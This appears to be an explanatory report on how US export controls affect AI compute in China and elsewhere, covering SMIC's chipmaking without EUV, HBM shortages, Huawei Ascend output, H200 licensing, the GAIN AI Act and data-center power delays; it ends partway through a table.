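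Analysts compare chip supplies in H100-equivalents (H100e), usually by dividing a chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100. An H200 counts as one H100e because it is no faster at arithmetic than the H100. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The imports China is missing are therefore large compared with its own production.

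The controls also raise the cost of the compute that Chinese companies get. *Why America Wins*, a 2025 analysis by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, tentatively estimated that Chinese companies paid about 60 percent more for compute than they would have without the controls.

### How SMIC makes advanced chips without EUV

China's leading foundry, SMIC, cannot buy EUV machines, so it prints its finest patterns with the older 193 nm machines. The closest spacing between lines that a machine can print in one exposure is

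spacing = 2k × λ/NA

Here λ is the wavelength, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and k depends on the process but cannot fall below 0.25. The best 193 nm machines have an NA of 1.35, so their limit is about 71 nm. A typical 7 nm process needs wires about 40 nm apart and parts of transistors about 30 nm apart. EUV machines with an NA of 0.33 have a limit of about 20 nm.

SMIC therefore has to build a single layer from several patterns. It can print every second line, etch those lines into the wafer, coat the wafer again, and print the remaining lines in the gaps. Another method starts with widely spaced lines. The foundry deposits a film on both sides of each line and removes the original, which leaves two thinner lines in its place. Repeating this produces four lines. Further exposures cut the lines to the right lengths.

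Every extra round of patterning takes time on the machines and has to line up with earlier rounds to within a few nanometres. If a layer needs three exposures instead of one, a machine can finish only a third as many layers. Extra rounds also lower yield. If each round ruins 1 percent of the dies, ten layers with one round each leave 90 percent of the dies working, but with three rounds each they leave only 74 percent.

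Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should increase that density by only about 20 percent. Epoch AI does not expect SMIC to get past the equivalent of 5 nm before the end of the decade, or China to have its own EUV-class machines until after 2030.

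A chip designer can make up for low transistor density with larger dies, but a smaller share of them work. If 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, as Epoch AI assumes for illustration, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate.

This is probably why Huawei moved to smaller dies in its Ascend accelerators. The Ascend 910C, its main chip in 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC reportedly made many of them. The newer Ascend 950 depends more on SMIC and has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. At the defect rate in the phone example, a wafer would yield enough working dies for about 7 accelerators with the larger dies and 24 with the smaller ones. Spare circuits would raise both figures, but the smaller dies would still yield many more accelerators per wafer.

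SMIC's wafers were probably not the main limit on the number of Chinese accelerators in 2026. In 2025 SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's advanced capacity to grow from 45,000 wafers a month that year to 60,000 in 2026. At 24 accelerators per wafer, making 1.5 million accelerators would take about one month of that output. Even if the true yield were a third as high, it would take about three months. But many of the same wafers are also needed for phone chips and by rival designers such as Cambricon, which wants to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026. Tom's Hardware therefore still treats SMIC's capacity and yields as a limit for Cambricon. Huawei is also expanding its own factories, and The Decoder reports that SemiAnalysis thought they could match SMIC's capacity by 2026.

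### Too little memory

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both consider HBM the tighter limit. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the US ban on HBM, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. After that, Chinese chipmakers will depend on smuggled memory and on domestic producers, chiefly CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker.

CXMT is behind its foreign rivals in yield and performance. According to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), only 20 to 30 percent of its HBM3E chips meet specifications, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix. In tests, the chips performed closer to SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3. In late October, CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. According to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*, it was already making small quantities,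 which may have been the samples it sent to chip designers.

At a 25 percent yield, CXMT needs 2.8 times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same number of working chips. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to use 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier. At CXMT's current yield, those wafers would produce about as much usable memory as 11,000 wafers at SK Hynix. The forecast for 2028 is 100,000 wafers a month, so higher yields and more wafers could multiply Chinese HBM output many times.

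Prices suggest a severe shortage. Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller Chinese designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 percent in September, and smuggled HBM can cost several times the normal price, Reuters reported. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened. Huawei also postponed selling its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand in China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

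Huawei has partly worked around the shortage by making two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950PR probably uses memory similar to the kind in phones, which is slower than HBM but easier to get. Huawei designed it for reading a user's prompt, a stage that needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data from memory. The 950DT has HBM and is better at generating the answer.

### How many Ascend chips Huawei makes

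Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e. It arrived at the 2026 figure by working out how many chips each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
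| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column counts each Ascend 950 as half an H100 and assigns the rest of the total to the 910C. About 43 percent of Huawei's 2026 compute therefore depends on foreign HBM, and most of that HBM comes from a stockpile that Huawei can use only once.

Over the same year, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100e. Huawei's output would be a little under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of the uncertainty range. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei makes about 80 percent of China's domestic AI compute, so all Chinese designers together would produce around 1.1 million H100e.

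Other estimates often differ because they count different things. SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 Ascends for 2025, almost the same as Epoch AI. It also estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 2.9 million dies from TSMC, enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs, which need two dies each. Bloomberg's forecast that output would double in 2026, published in Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, covers only Huawei's top chip, not all Ascends.

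Estimates depend even more on whether they include foreign memory. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output at about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, or about one two-hundredth if Huawei used only Chinese HBM. The Council on Foreign Relations writes that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That could be true if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, but a hundred times its total 2026 output would be 88 million H100e, nearly four times what Nvidia is making this year.

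Huawei's expected revenue gives some reason to doubt the count of 1.5 million chips. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, which would be only $8,000 per chip at that count. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for a 950DT. At that price, the 950DTs alone would bring in $6.4 billion, leaving less than $5,000 for each of the other chips. Huawei may be selling fewer chips or charging less than Epoch AI assumes. It also keeps some chips for its own data centers, which may not count as sales.

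### Smuggled chips and rented compute

CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand accelerators were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If the typical smuggled chip was about as fast as an H100, 140,000 chips would provide about 16 percent as much compute as Huawei's 2026 output. At the top of the range, smuggling would be one of China's main sources of compute.

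Smuggling also adds to China's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI's model estimates that the HBM smuggled in 2025 and 2026 is enough for about 230,000 Ascend chips, though Epoch AI calls this estimate highly speculative. In an extreme case where Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese producers supply to it, the smuggled HBM would cost more than $40 billion, and Huawei would still make only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

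Evidence on rented compute is even weaker, because data centers rarely disclose their customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how much compute China is using unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

The location of the world's advanced AI chips puts a rough limit on how much compute Chinese companies can add by renting abroad. AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the US had about 75 percent of these chips, China 15 percent and all other countries 10 percent. If Chinese companies had rented a third of the chips in those other countries, that would have added about 22 percent to their supply at home. The figure for 2026 could be higher, because they may also have rented chips in the US, and data centers in Southeast Asia have grown since 2024.

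The November rule has not yet reduced these rentals much, because operators that already serve large Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a license. A company that then loses access to 1,000 H100s would need about 2,000 Ascend 950DTs to match their arithmetic speed. Huawei lacks memory for those chips, so in the short run the rule will probably raise Chinese chip prices more than production.

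### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China by AI computing capacity. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated in November 2026 that it had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

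Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 81,000 H100e, up from 41,000 in May, and projects 141,000 for early 2028. Epoch AI used satellite images to see which buildings were finished and how much cooling equipment they had. It estimated the buildings' power from their cooling equipment, then estimated the number and type of chips from that power, company disclosures and the chips Huawei had available. The images don't show how full the racks are, so Epoch AI assumes they are about 76 percent full, based on a reported figure for the area.

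The gap has probably grown since then. By 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* listed the American site at 1,475,000 H100e, which would give Horinger about 5.5 percent as much compute. Colossus 2 alone has about 1.7 times as much compute as all the Ascend chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

Two sites are a limited basis for comparing the two countries, because China spreads its chips across many data centers. Horinger holds only about as much compute as Huawei makes in five weeks. A shortage of buildings does not explain the gap in compute. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that China has more than 24 gigawatts of data centers, compared with 56 in the US.

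Less efficient chips add to the problem. Horinger uses about 2,100 watts for each H100e, compared with around 1,300 for a real H100 and its share of the server. China's abundant electricity makes this less of a constraint.

James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, relays a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a larger site with only domestic chips and switched on part of it. At Horinger's efficiency, a full gigawatt would power about 480,000 H100e, more than half of Huawei's 2026 output, so Z.ai will probably need a long time to fill the site, even if it buys from several chipmakers.

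### What DeepSeek's use of Ascend chips shows

Chinese chips are already good enough to serve a popular model. On 1 December, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950 and said the system was handling substantial live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

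Those are good speeds for users, but the workload was favourable. The average request had about 98,000 input tokens, and DeepSeek had already processed and stored 97.2 percent of them, leaving fewer than 3,000 new ones, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). DeepSeek also used the 950DT, the version that needs scarce HBM, so this result does not show that Huawei can supply many more of these systems.

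Huawei's Ascend chips are better suited to running models than their H100e figures suggest, because those figures leave out memory bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its 2028 output would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's in arithmetic speed but 3.2 percent in memory bandwidth.

Training has been harder. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. There have been signs of progress since then. The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim among others.

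Analysts disagree about Huawei's software. Epoch AI considers it years behind Nvidia's, while *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) calls it mature and predicts that DeepSeek will rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. They may disagree partly because DeepSeek's engineers can write their own low-level code for Huawei's Ascend chips, which most companies cannot do. DeepSeek publishes that code, which makes the chips more useful to others.

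### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

One view is that the controls will keep China short of compute for years because they limit the machines and memory its chipmakers need. AI Futures Project forecast in 2025 that China might make large numbers of advanced chips on its own in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if the US enforced its controls strictly and extended them to key equipment and components. The other view is that the controls guarantee Chinese chipmakers a market and so help China develop an independent supply sooner. Graylin argues that denying China American chips "will only accelerate the drive for domestic alternatives", although he accepts that the equipment controls have limited Chinese manufacturers in the near term.

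The two views are partly compatible, since controls on finished chips raise demand for Huawei's products while controls on chipmaking machines and HBM limit how many it can make. Chinese chipmakers already had more orders than they could fill in 2026, so a larger guaranteed market would not have raised their output much that year. The extra demand did let them charge more, which gives them money to expand.

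CXMT is the best evidence for the second view. If customers could order freely from SK Hynix, few would buy expensive memory from a line where at least 70 percent of the chips fail. Making HBM in volume should help CXMT raise its yields. But Reuters reports that CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, so the December 2024 memory ban may have sped up an existing project. Beijing also wanted a domestic chip industry long before the 2022 controls.

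Beijing's policy weakens the claim that US controls guarantee the market. Beijing requires approval for purchases of the H200, and Tom's Hardware reports that domestic suppliers are under pressure to meet up to 80 percent of demand. Huawei would therefore keep many of its customers even if the US allowed more sales. Supporters of the second view can reply that Beijing learned from the controls not to depend on American chips. That is plausible, but if so, lifting the controls now might not reverse their effect.

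Forecasts of Chinese output favour the first view, at least until 2028. Epoch AI breaks down Nvidia's lead over a Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM:

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | About 200 times | About 100 times |

CXMT's expansion closes most of the memory gap in this forecast, but Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's, partly because SMIC has no EUV machines. Equipment then becomes a larger part of China's disadvantage. For 2030, Epoch AI also considers an optimistic case in which Chinese memory makers use 18 times as many wafers for HBM as at the end of 2026. In that case, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e, fewer than Nvidia is making in 2026.

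Huawei hopes to get around the equipment controls by stacking one layer of logic on another. This could double the number of transistors in a given area without finer patterns, and many of the tools required are outside the US controls. Huawei has started with a phone chip, but it does not plan a stacked Ascend AI chip until 2030. Stacking large, hot AI dies is much harder, and Nvidia is expected to do it in 2028 with a far more advanced process. The second view could prove right about the 2030s even if China remains short of compute until then.

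The controls could speed up Chinese chip production and still leave China with less compute. They would increase its total supply only if they added more domestic production than they blocked in imports. All Chinese designers combined will make about 1.1 million H100e in 2026. Even if the controls had caused all of that production, importing three million H200s would have provided nearly three times as much compute.

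The effect of relaxing the controls would depend on which ones the US relaxed. More licenses for Nvidia chips would add little compute while Beijing discourages companies from buying them. Foreign HBM would help Huawei build more accelerators within months, but it would also take customers from CXMT. Beijing could restrict those imports too to protect CXMT, but China would then produce fewer accelerators.

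## How the controls affect supply in the rest of the world

If Nvidia made three million H200s for China, it would need memory, wafers and packaging. Its suppliers could make these chips in addition to everything Nvidia sells elsewhere if they had spare capacity, but otherwise they would make fewer chips for other buyers. Export controls can therefore make compute easier or harder to get outside China, depending on what they restrict and how much spare capacity factories have.

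### Moving supply and shrinking it

A ban on selling finished chips mostly shifts a fixed output between buyers, while a ban on selling machines and other inputs can reduce world output. Suppose factories outside China make 100 accelerators a year and sell 20 of them to Chinese buyers, and Chinese factories make another 20 using foreign machines and memory. A ban on chip sales would send the 20 imported accelerators to other buyers and leave world output at 120. A ban on inputs that cut Chinese production to 5 would lower world output to 105.

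| Policy | Rest of the world gets | China gets | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Ban on finished chips | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Ban on machines and inputs | 80 | 25 | 105 |
| Both bans | 100 | 5 | 105 |

The ban on finished chips gives the rest of the world 20 accelerators that would otherwise have gone to China. The ban on inputs eliminates 15 accelerators that Chinese buyers would have used, so nobody else loses any directly. On its own, though, this ban would probably lead Chinese companies to bid for more imports. The US has both kinds of ban, so the last row is closest to the actual situation.

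Prices suggest that Chinese buyers would, if they could, buy many more of the chips that now go to buyers elsewhere. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). That is about $115,000 per chip, while buyers elsewhere paid roughly $68,000 per GPU for a new B300 system. Beijing's own import restrictions explain part of the gap.

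The table applies when factories outside China are full. When they have spare capacity, a ban on finished chips also reduces supply, because nobody makes the chips that Chinese buyers would have ordered. A ban on inputs may not reduce world output much if the input is scarce. When ASML is sold out of EUV machines, a machine that SMIC cannot buy goes to TSMC or a memory maker, which can probably make more working chips with it. The world still loses some output because SMIC's existing plants and engineers produce less without EUV.

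### How much memory the 2024 ban moved

The export controls ban sales of HBM, a scarce input, to China. By late 2025, four US designers were using nearly all of the world's supply. Epoch AI attributes this to both the collapse of Chinese demand and the growth of US demand, but does not say how much each contributed.

The four designers spent about $20 billion more on HBM in 2025 than in 2024, while the whole market grew by only $17 billion, so everyone else must have spent about $3 billion less. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China in December 2024, worth about $1.4 billion, or $200 each. At that price, the 13 million stacks that Chinese companies stockpiled would have cost $2.6 billion. By this rough estimate, the departure of Chinese buyers from the market could account for most of the $3 billion drop.

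On this estimate, the ban accounts for at most about 15 percent of the designers' extra HBM, and new production accounts for the rest. The true share could easily be half or twice that, because the $3 billion is a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers, and the two sources date purchases differently. Chinese demand would also have grown without the ban, so the ban may have freed more memory for other buyers in 2026 than in 2025.

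The low price suggests that Chinese companies were mostly buying older or smaller stacks. US designers' accelerators contained about $3,000 of memory on average in 2025, or $375 a stack if each had eight stacks. Nvidia probably could not have used the cheaper stacks in a B300, so US designers would have benefited only after memory makers switched production to newer types.

### Two H200s for one B300

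Allowing H200 exports has the opposite effect to a ban, because it moves supply towards China. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM and a B300 has 288, so the exchange rate is

288 / 141 ≈ 2.04

When memory limits production, making two H200s means making about one fewer B300. The ratio is similar for processor silicon, since an H200 contains one large die and a B300 contains two. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says more generally that Hopper chips (such as the H200) and Blackwell chips (such as the B300) compete for much of the same memory, logic and packaging.

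Replacing one B300 with two H200s reduces the world's computing power. On 8-bit numbers, two H200s together perform about 3,960 trillion operations a second, 12 percent fewer than the roughly 4,500 trillion of one B300, although they have 20 percent more memory bandwidth. The loss is larger for work that can use 4-bit numbers, which the B300 handles much faster. Its 4-bit speed gives it a TPP of about 60,000, nearly twice the 31,700 of two H200s.

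In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. If all of these were H200s and memory was the limit, they would displace the following:

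| | H200s | B300s displaced | Share of Nvidia's 2026 computing power (8-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 290,000 | 3% |
| Approved | 879,000 | 430,000 | 4% |
| Requested | 3.4 million | 1.7 million | 16% |

The approved exports would therefore have only a small effect on other buyers, even if Nvidia shipped them all in one year. Approving every request would have taken about a sixth of Nvidia's output, enough to raise prices noticeably. The licenses also cover AMD chips, so these figures are approximate.

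Nvidia's actual sales were smaller. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $25,000 per chip, that is about 96,000 H200s, or 47,000 B300s.

These sales are hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 chips, which would cost $15 billion at the same price. Nvidia may have sold many of the chips in the previous quarter or not yet recorded the revenue, or Reuters's two anonymous sources may have overestimated the stockpile.

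### When H200 exports displace fewer B300s

Chips that Nvidia has already made need no new memory, so selling them to China does not reduce B300 production. When Hopper rents were falling in 2025, such sales would have deprived other buyers of very little. By November 2026, H200s were renting for more than $6 an hour, so even old stock had other potential users. At $5 an hour, leaving 600,000 H200s idle would mean about $2 billion a month in lost rent, although putting them all on the market at once would lower the price.

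An H200 uses 8-layer memory stacks, while a B300 uses 12-layer ones. If a memory maker can produce good 8-layer stacks but not yet good 12-layer ones, its output can go into H200s without reducing the number of B300s.

Displacement is also smaller if 3 nm wafers are the bottleneck, because Nvidia's Rubin chips need them but the H200 uses an older 4 nm process. H200 orders could still slow Rubin production a little by giving TSMC a reason to keep tools on older nodes instead of converting them to 3 nm.

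Chinese companies are also buying products that need no HBM. Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which US rules allow. RTX Pro cards use ordinary graphics memory and do not need CoWoS packaging. They still use processor wafers and memory production lines, so this demand shifts pressure to those parts of the supply chain.

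### Conditions meant to protect American buyers

When the Bureau of Industry and Security eased its policy on H200 exports to China in January 2026, it tried to prevent them from making chips scarcer in the US. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an exporter to certify that its sales to China will not delay any US customer's order for its advanced chips, "taking into account normal lead times". The exporter must also certify that production for China will not divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users.

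A third condition limits the total TPP of each product exported to China and Macau to half of the total the company has shipped for US use since the product's launch. If US users had received 1.6 million H200s, Nvidia could export up to 800,000. Because the cap depends on past sales, it can allow large exports of an old chip even when factories have no spare capacity. The Institute for Progress estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips.

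Read literally, the certification about delays could block nearly all new production for China when memory is sold out. The phrase "normal lead times" makes the certification more flexible. If American customers normally wait six months, a company can argue that a six-month wait is not a delay.

The rule mentions foundry capacity but not memory. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, argued in January that the memory shortage would still limit licenses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). Nvidia said it could fill all approved orders. BIS later approved more than 879,000 chips in a year when neoclouds waited months for Blackwell clusters, so it probably either interpreted the conditions generously or expected many of the chips to come from existing stock.

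The conditions protect only customers in the US who will use the chips there. They don't protect a Japanese cloud company or an American company building a data center in Malaysia. Nvidia could therefore meet the conditions by making buyers in other countries wait longer.

### The GAIN AI Act

Congress had considered stronger protection. The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act would have given US customers a right of first refusal on a chipmaker's chips before it could get an export license. The Senate included the act in the annual defense bill it passed in October 2025.

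The effect of a proposal to give American buyers priority for chips would have depended on which exports it covered. Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) described a version that put Americans ahead of all foreign buyers, including allies, which would have left less for Europe and Japan. By December, Tom's Hardware was describing priority over buyers in China and other countries under US arms restrictions, which could have left more for allies.

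Nvidia replied that its worldwide sales "do not deprive U.S. customers of anything". CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* also argued there was no shortage. It quoted Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said in July 2025 that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years.

That was a reasonable view of the market for older chips at the time, since H100 rental prices were still falling. It became much less convincing in early 2026, when rental capacity sold out. When output is fixed, a chip that Nvidia sells abroad is one that an American company cannot buy, even if Nvidia has never cancelled an American order to serve a foreign customer.

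A better objection is that extra paperwork could delay exports of chips that no American company wants. CSIS notes that the act would have covered older chips that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier controls. One of these, the H20, is much slower than an H200, so US buyers have little reason to buy it, and offering it to them first would mostly delay the export.

The White House also opposed the act because it wanted American companies to sell more chips worldwide, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*. Lawmakers reportedly left the act out of the final defense bill after Nvidia's chief executive met President Trump and members of Congress. The H200 rule of January 2026 includes a weaker version of the idea. The exporter certifies that US supply is sufficient, but American customers get no right to claim the chips.

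### Does losing Chinese revenue reduce investment?

CSIS argues that restricting exports reduces American chipmakers' revenue and slows innovation over time. The Bureau of Industry and Security similarly justified allowing H200 sales by saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This argument is weak when chipmakers can sell everything they make to other buyers.

Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips and sell them all outside China for $30,000 each, while Chinese buyers would pay $33,000 each for 20 of them. A ban would cost Nvidia $60,000, because it would sell those 20 chips elsewhere for $600,000 instead of $660,000. The price difference could be larger in practice. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) suggested that Chinese demand could let Nvidia raise its average prices by enough to offset the 25 percent charge on H200 exports.

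Nvidia has also kept other business in China. The RTX Pro cards that three Chinese companies ordered have a combined list price of more than $35 billion, nearly 15 times the licensed Hopper sales in the latest quarter. Some of these orders may not become sales, but they suggest that the controls have done more to change what Chinese companies buy than to eliminate Nvidia's revenue there.

The argument is stronger for toolmakers in 2023 and 2024, when TSMC and the big memory makers were investing less than in 2022. If BIS blocked a machine sale to a Chinese factory then, the toolmaker was less likely to find another buyer and had less reason to expand. That may have contributed to the tool shortage of 2026, though Chinese factories could still buy many older machines.

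If suppliers could count on Chinese customers, they would build more capacity over several years, but those customers would use much of the extra output. The rest of the world might then have about as much compute as it would under a ban on sales to China. It would gain more if the additional sales helped pay for research and better chips.

Suppliers also cannot rely on Chinese demand while either government can block it at short notice. In December 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia was considering making more H200s for China. In its annual report in February 2026, Nvidia said it had licenses for only small quantities and had earned nothing from them, according to IBS Electronics, an electronics vendor. Sales began later that year and then stopped. A memory maker would take a large risk by building a plant for such orders.

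### Licensing delays and where companies build

Licenses can also move compute between countries that are not the main target of the controls. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated with a model that opening three months late costs a 100-megawatt data center in the US about $178 million, or nearly 2 percent of its lifetime value. That is slightly more than a 20 percent tariff on its servers would cost. They did not model licensing separately, but a wait for chips has a similar effect if the building is otherwise ready.

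Even a moderate delay could change how Gulf sites rank against sites elsewhere. In the model, a large project takes an estimated 22 months from approval to operation in the United Arab Emirates and 24 months in the US, and the Emirates ranks first among ten countries. In one war scenario, a six-month delay combined with higher construction and insurance costs leaves returns there 1.7 percent below those in the US. With an 18-month delay, the Emirates falls to fourth. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia have needed licenses for advanced chips since 2023, so developers have to allow for the risk of delay when choosing a site.

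The November 2026 rule exempts companies with a US headquarters from the new licenses, so in Southeast Asia it may change who owns the data centers more than how many there are. If a local operator has to wait three months for chips and an American competitor does not, customers and lenders have good reason to prefer the American company. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers, which would make it harder to move spare capacity between customers.

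Beijing's rules also affect where chips are located. ByteDance and Tencent have US licenses for up to 100,000 H200s each but must keep most of them outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Yet US licensing policy is stricter for Chinese companies' data centers abroad than for those in China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. Hong Kong is therefore one of the few places acceptable to both governments, which may help explain the stockpile there.

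Licensing delays reduce the world's compute only if chips or data centers stand idle. An accelerator that waits three months for a license loses about 6 percent of a four-year working life. In a sold-out market, Nvidia can usually send it to another customer. But if that customer is still waiting for electricity while the original buyer's data center in Malaysia has power and no chips, redirecting the accelerator leaves the world with less working compute.

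## How data centers get electricity and where the delays arise

A shortage of electricity in Virginia limits how many finished accelerators can run, but TSMC's factories in Taiwan keep making and shipping chips at first. Buyers without power store their chips, resell them or ask for later delivery. Chip production falls only if buyers stay short of power long enough to order less.

The delays arise mostly because companies can build data centers faster than utilities can expand the grid. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) that developers typically complete a data center in one to two years, but that a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places.

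### What power costs and what waiting costs

GPUs use only about 40 percent of the power in an AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The rest goes to other processors, networking, cooling and losses. A 1,000-watt accelerator therefore needs about 2.5 kilowatts in total, and a 700-watt H100 about 1.75. With a round figure of 2 kilowatts and a price of $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one accelerator costs

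2 kW × $0.10 = $0.20 an hour

In late November, an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour and a B200 for $9.07. Electricity came to about 7 percent of the H100's rent and 2 or 3 percent of the B200's. If the price of power tripled, the cost would rise by $0.40 an hour, which is less than the B200's rent moved in some weeks that autumn.

The same conclusion holds for large customers, who pay lower rents. A gigawatt of power costs about $0.9 billion a year at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, while renting a gigawatt of compute costs $10 to $13 billion a year, according to figures in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview. Paying triple for power would add about $1.75 billion a year. Each month of delay costs the operator around $1 billion in revenue, so paying triple for a year is worthwhile if it lets the data center open two months earlier.

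That comparison slightly overstates the case for expensive power, because an operator that has not yet bought its chips also postpones paying for them. If only half of the lost revenue would have been profit, the break-even point is nearly four months, which is still much shorter than the several years developers often wait.

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (March 2025) found that developers cared far more about how soon they could get power than about its price. It gives the example of xAI, whose Memphis data center ran on rented gas generators small enough to move by road, although they cost much more to run than a large power plant. According to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), the site could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid when it opened in 2024, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of turbines. xAI planned to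 switch to grid power after the utility upgraded the connection and keep the generators as a backup.

### From request to switching on

To build a 500-megawatt data center, a developer secures land and asks the local utility or grid operator for a connection. In much of the US, these requests have long cost little, and operators have handled them in the order they arrived. Developers therefore have good reason to apply early, before they have customers, and sometimes to apply in several places for a single project.

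In December 2024, large customers, about three quarters of them data centers, had pending requests for around 63 gigawatts from Texas's main grid. By January 2026, pending requests exceeded 230 gigawatts, nearly three times the highest demand the grid has ever served. Developers will never build most of these projects, but the grid operator cannot easily tell which requests are serious.

Engineers then model the grid at peak demand with the new data center added. They identify which lines and transformers would overload, and they estimate the cost of upgrading them. If the developer accepts the estimate, engineers do a second study to work out the physical connection and its price. The developer can then sign an agreement or withdraw.

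When a project withdraws, engineers may have to repeat the studies of later projects that assumed it would pay for a new power line. Works in Progress reports an extreme case in which a repeated study raised a wind farm's bill for grid upgrades from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating. Many grid operators now study projects in groups to reduce the effect of any one withdrawal.

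After the agreement, the utility builds the upgrades. A site beside a strong transmission line may need little more than a substation, while one in a congested area may need a new line. In 2024 the Institute for Progress described ten-year delays in getting permits for new lines.

The substation lowers the voltage from the hundreds of thousands of volts on a transmission line to a level the site can distribute. This requires large transformers, along with circuit breakers that cut the current during a fault. The IEA puts the average wait for transformers at two to three years. A more recent commentary, NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*, puts it at four to five. The difference may be partly due to size, since the largest transformers usually take longest. The IEA's figure is the better guide to a typical order.

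| Step | Reported duration | Common cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Request and studies | 34 months for the median US power plant | Speculative requests, repeated studies |
| New transmission line | Up to 10 years or so | Permits |
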